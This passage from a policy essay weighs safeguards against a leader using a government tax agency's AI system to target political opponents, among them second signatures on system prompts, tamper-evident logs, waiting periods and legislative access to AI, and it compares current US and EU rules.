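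The second proposal would require two authorities to approve any change to the system's standing instructions. The system would accept new instructions only with both authorities' digital signatures. Everyday casework would go on as before, but the agency would be slower to correct a faulty instruction. It could limit that problem by letting either signer alone switch the system off or restore the previous instructions.

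The second signer would see the disguised rule and could ask why young organisations matter. Whether she stopped it would depend on how much she knew about tax and politics. If the aide entered the list of names as an individual request, she would never see it, so the second-signature requirement would also have to cover requests that name taxpayers.

It is also hard to find a second signer an American president can't control. If she works for the executive, the president may be able to dismiss her, especially after *Trump v. Slaughter*. If she answers to Congress, the arrangement may be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive power to an officer it can remove. Countries with other constitutions may be freer to use an independent auditor.

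### Logs and waiting periods

Logs are meant to give courts and legislatures the information they need to react, and waiting periods are meant to give them the time. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a short code that a computer calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If somebody alters an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones. The agency could send the latest code to a court and a legislative auditor every day. They would learn nothing about any taxpayer from it, but could later use it to prove that someone had rewritten the log. The Forethought report suggests a similar code, or fingerprint, for AI models, with copies of the fingerprint kept in several safe places. An agency could fingerprint its system prompts too.

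The log would record the list of names and who entered it. To detect the disguised rule, an auditor could run the old and new instructions on the same tax returns. If the old instructions selected 1% of taxpayers, they would pick about two of the 200 campaign staff, while the new ones would pick nearly all of them. But unless the auditor checked where the selected people worked, he would see only that the new instructions picked a few thousand more consultants. The log would not record anything the aide did on a separate system.

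Logs cost little to store, but somebody has to read them, and any tax records in them are confidential. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could audit the government's systems without revealing sensitive information. A leader could order the agency to stop sending the codes, but the court and the auditor would notice within a day.

A waiting period would delay any large change by, say, 30 days, during which the agency would have to show it to a legislative committee. Redirecting the agency would then take a month instead of minutes. Publishing the change would alert more people, but publishing audit rules also helps tax cheats. The committee might catch the disguised rule, but it would miss the list of names because the list doesn't change any rule. Urgent changes would need an exception, which someone trying to capture the agency would be tempted to use.

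A warning doesn't stop a government that is willing to wait. The Trump administration reclassified civil servants despite overwhelmingly hostile public comments.

### People and machines that can raise the alarm

An agency could also keep officials with the power to refuse at the points where a mistake or an abuse would do the most harm. AI would then not do all of the staff's work, which fits the hybrid institutions that Bullock and colleagues recommend. The choice of points matters. If the tax agency opens 200,000 audits a year and an official spends half an hour approving each one, the agency needs about 50 full-time officials for this task. Each would see about 4,000 files a year, of which about four would belong to the campaign staff, and would probably notice nothing unusual. Two or three officials who approved the selection rules and any list of names would cost less and be more likely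 to notice that the campaign staff were being targeted.

These officials would need protection from dismissal, which the American government has been removing from senior staff. A leader could also leave their posts empty and then complain about the backlog.

Software might do some of this reporting. Davidson and colleagues propose configuring AI to alert independent bodies if someone asks it for help with a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report abuses to Congress, send live updates to its committees and answer its subpoenas automatically. Such reporting would restore some of the risk of a leak that automation removes. If the system refused an aide's request for 200 audits, the aide could no longer just rephrase it and try again, because an inspector would already have the original request. But nothing obvious would prompt the system to report the disguised rule.

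False alarms could make such reports useless. Suppose the system receives a million instructions a year, ten of them improper. If it reports nine of the ten and wrongly reports one in a thousand of the rest, the inspector receives nine real reports and about 1,000 false ones. Fear of being reported might also stop officials from using the system to think through difficult cases. And a report helps only if its recipient is free to act. O'Keefe and colleagues list mass firings of inspectors general among the recent strains on American checks and balances, so a committee that includes the opposition may be a safer recipient.

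The last proposal is to give courts and legislatures AI as good as the executive's. Davidson and his co-authors want trusted outsiders to have the same access to powerful models as the head of state. With that access, a committee could test the disguised rule on past returns in an afternoon, and a court could discover that 200 separate complainants had all worked for one campaign. But both would need the agency's data.

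The US Senate is far from having equal access to AI. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, reported that its staff could use three chatbots for official work but no AI agents. Senate policy bars tools that can access internal drives and email on their own. The ban is a reasonable precaution, particularly if the supplier also depends on the executive for contracts, but it leaves Senate staff with weaker tools than some of the agencies they oversee. Congress could change this without the executive's permission, and a president would find it hard to take the tools away.

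### What exists in late 2026

The table compares what each safeguard slows with the nearest thing to it in current rules.

| Safeguard | What it slows | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to refuse illegal orders | All work where the law is unclear | Duties on officials, not on AI | The AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring |
| Several suppliers | Installation | Guidance against depending on one supplier | General rules on competitive purchasing |
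| Second approval | Changes of direction | No general rule for system prompts | Two people must confirm some biometric matches, but need not approve instructions |
| Tamper-evident logs | Very little | General duties to keep records | Logs for high-risk systems, but not necessarily tamper-evident ones |
| Waiting period | Changes of direction | Public comment on many formal rules | An assessment before some high-risk uses, with no fixed wait |
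| Officials who can refuse | All work at the chosen points | Human oversight of high-impact AI, which agencies can waive | Limits on fully automated decisions, with exceptions |
| AI that reports abuses | Little, apart from checking the reports | A research question | A research question |
| Equal tools | Nothing | Chatbots for Senate staff | Each parliament decides |

American rules on public comment generally exempt internal procedures, and an agency could argue that a system prompt is one. The human oversight requirement comes from the White House budget office, so a president can change it without Congress.

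European law has stronger written safeguards. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal effects, but national law can authorise exceptions. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. They would also add little protection in the tax example, because the Act's preamble says that systems for tax authorities' administrative work should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

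Germany's tax code covers the example better. When tax offices use automated risk management, officials must examine the cases it flags and a random sample of others. An official therefore has a chance to ask why a campaign worker is on the list, but may not see the other 199 cases. Outside the EU, Britain relaxed its limits on automated decisions in 2025, but people can still ask for a human to intervene.

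New American legislation has made little progress. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which calls for standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents in government and company networks. The bill might help an agency find an AI agent that nobody had authorised, but the agency would probably not see its own audit system as rogue if the system did exactly what the president's aide wanted.

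### Could a leader simply remove them?

The main objection to all these proposals is that the executive buys the AI and writes many of the rules for using it. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) substantially changed its standard AI contract clause within seven months. The first draft, in March, would have let the government use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the supplier's safety policies, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. After companies objected, the June draft limited use to the work described in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

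The final version of the policy also removed a ban on suppliers building "partisan or ideological judgments" into their models, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must now make reasonable efforts to have models answer factually, and must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's guardrails. This notice protects an agency from its supplier, but not the public from an agency that weakens the guardrails itself, because nobody has to tell Congress. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, and the policy lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule.

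Courts might not stop the executive from choosing more obedient suppliers. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, and the majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they expect some to hold. They argue that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The GSA clause weakens this argument because it overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But a supplier still has to sign, and companies' objections led to the March licence being narrowed. Suppliers acting together could therefore win some limits, provided none was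 eager to take the others' business.

This argument is stronger for statutes, which are harder to pass than company policies but also harder to remove. Other powerful people may defend a safeguard that benefits them. For instance, members of Congress who receive an agency's logs would have a reason to object if the president cut them off. Such resistance is much less likely to help when the leader's party has a large and loyal majority, as Fidesz did.

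Davidson and his co-authors also think that many people would seize power only if the opportunity came easily. If so, even removable safeguards might prevent most attempts. Nixon's White House fits this idea fairly well, because it wanted loyalists inside the tax authority but never reversed the 1952 reform that kept them out. Orbán and Chávez were more determined, and a rule about system prompts would hardly have stopped either.

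A safeguard can still force a determined leader to act openly. Nobody outside the tax agency would see an aide edit an AI system's prompt, but if he first had to remove a second signer or end a waiting period, journalists and opposition politicians could ask why.

### The cost to lawful reform

Requiring a second signature and a 30-day wait also slows governments that are doing what voters elected them to do. A new government that wanted to process disability claims in a different order would have to meet the same requirements as one trying to capture the state. If the second signer had been appointed by the previous government, she could obstruct the change, as the judges PiS left on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal could obstruct its successor.

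Safeguards that apply only to changes of direction cause the least delay. A thirty-day waiting period is about 2% of a four-year term, and a government can run the waiting periods for many changes at the same time. Requiring officials to approve individual cases causes far more delay, because it slows claims every day, whether or not anyone is trying to capture the agency. That delay also gives an honest government a good reason to abolish the check.

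One compromise would let the second signer delay and publicise a change but not veto it. An elected government could then always make the change eventually, but so could a leader willing to accept the publicity. A full veto would let the signer stop that leader, but it would also let her hold up a lawful programme for years. O'Keefe and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about how much AI government should use, leave open which kinds of friction are essential to liberty. For the tax agency, a veto over audits of named people seems easier to justify than one over general rules, because elected governments often need to change tax policy but seldom have a good reason to choose whom to audit.
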